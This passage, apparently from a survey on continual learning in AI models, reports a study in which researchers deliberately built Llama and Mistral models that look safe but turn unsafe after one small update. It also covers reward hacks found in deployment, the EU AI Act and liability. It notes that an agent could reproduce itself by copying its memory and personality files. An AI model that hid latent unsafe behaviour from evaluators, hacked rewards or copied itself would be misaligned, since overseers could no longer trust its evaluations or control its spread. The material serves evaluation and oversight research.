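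The team also used a different method to build fragile versions of two language models. They trained each model to answer safely at first but unsafely after one update on 32 harmless instructions. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Before any update | After the same 32 instructions | After similar instructions | After maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
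| Llama, original | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 97.5 |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 92.3 |
| Mistral, original | 85.2 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8 | 4.4 | 23.2 | 85.3 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the original. Updating on maths problems did much less damage than updating on instructions, and the method failed when the researchers made the update ten times smaller. They had to build these models deliberately and do not claim that ordinary training produces them. But their results show that a model's answers alone cannot guarantee that it will stay safe after an update. Evaluators could get better evidence by running trial updates and testing the model again, or by examining its weights.

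Less dramatic damage does happen in practice. Chan cites findings that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a continual-learning problem, much like the loss of any other earlier skill. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the examples that change the weights most do the most harm, and leaving them out preserves more of the safety training while the model still learns its new task.

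### How continued learning could help

A model with fixed weights also keeps its faults until the next release. If an agent misbehaves in a situation its developers didn't foresee, they usually edit its instructions. With continued learning, they could retrain it immediately. Subramani and colleagues suggest that a company updating a model every day could include a little training in good character each time. They are unsure whether methods that teach skills well would teach values as well.

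Cursor's engineers argue from their experience with Composer that real use can also expose reward hacks that a simulation would miss. *Position* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning should continue after release as long as the system keeps getting useful feedback and testing continues. Its example is the ride company Lyft, which alternates between policies in live use to measure their effects.

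If an agent's memories were stored as readable text, overseers could inspect what it chose to remember as well as what it did. But text is also easy to copy, so an agent could reproduce itself without stealing any weights, by copying the files that define its personality and starting a new agent with them.

### Rules and company practice

The EU's AI Act already covers systems that keep learning. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, changes from learning during use are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the first assessment covered them. *Article 43.4*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, also requires the technical documentation to include these changes.

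In effect, this permits bounded updates, which would suit a device that recalibrates itself within a known range. But a provider could hardly determine in advance what a general-purpose agent will learn from a million conversations. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the EU's code of practice combines assessment before release with continued monitoring, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

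Companies can also let a model keep learning but test each new version before releasing it, as Cursor did with Composer. Subramani and colleagues think laboratories may do something similar with stronger learners, keeping them mostly in-house and regularly releasing tested snapshots.

Private copies that learn from their own users would be harder to regulate. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that the AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some rules based on the computing power used in training, which is a less reliable guide to what a model can do if it gains abilities later. Responsibility would also be less clear. Suppose a developer makes a model that does not discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The developer knew how to test for discrimination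 but no longer controlled what the model learned, and the agent who caused the change had little chance of noticing it.
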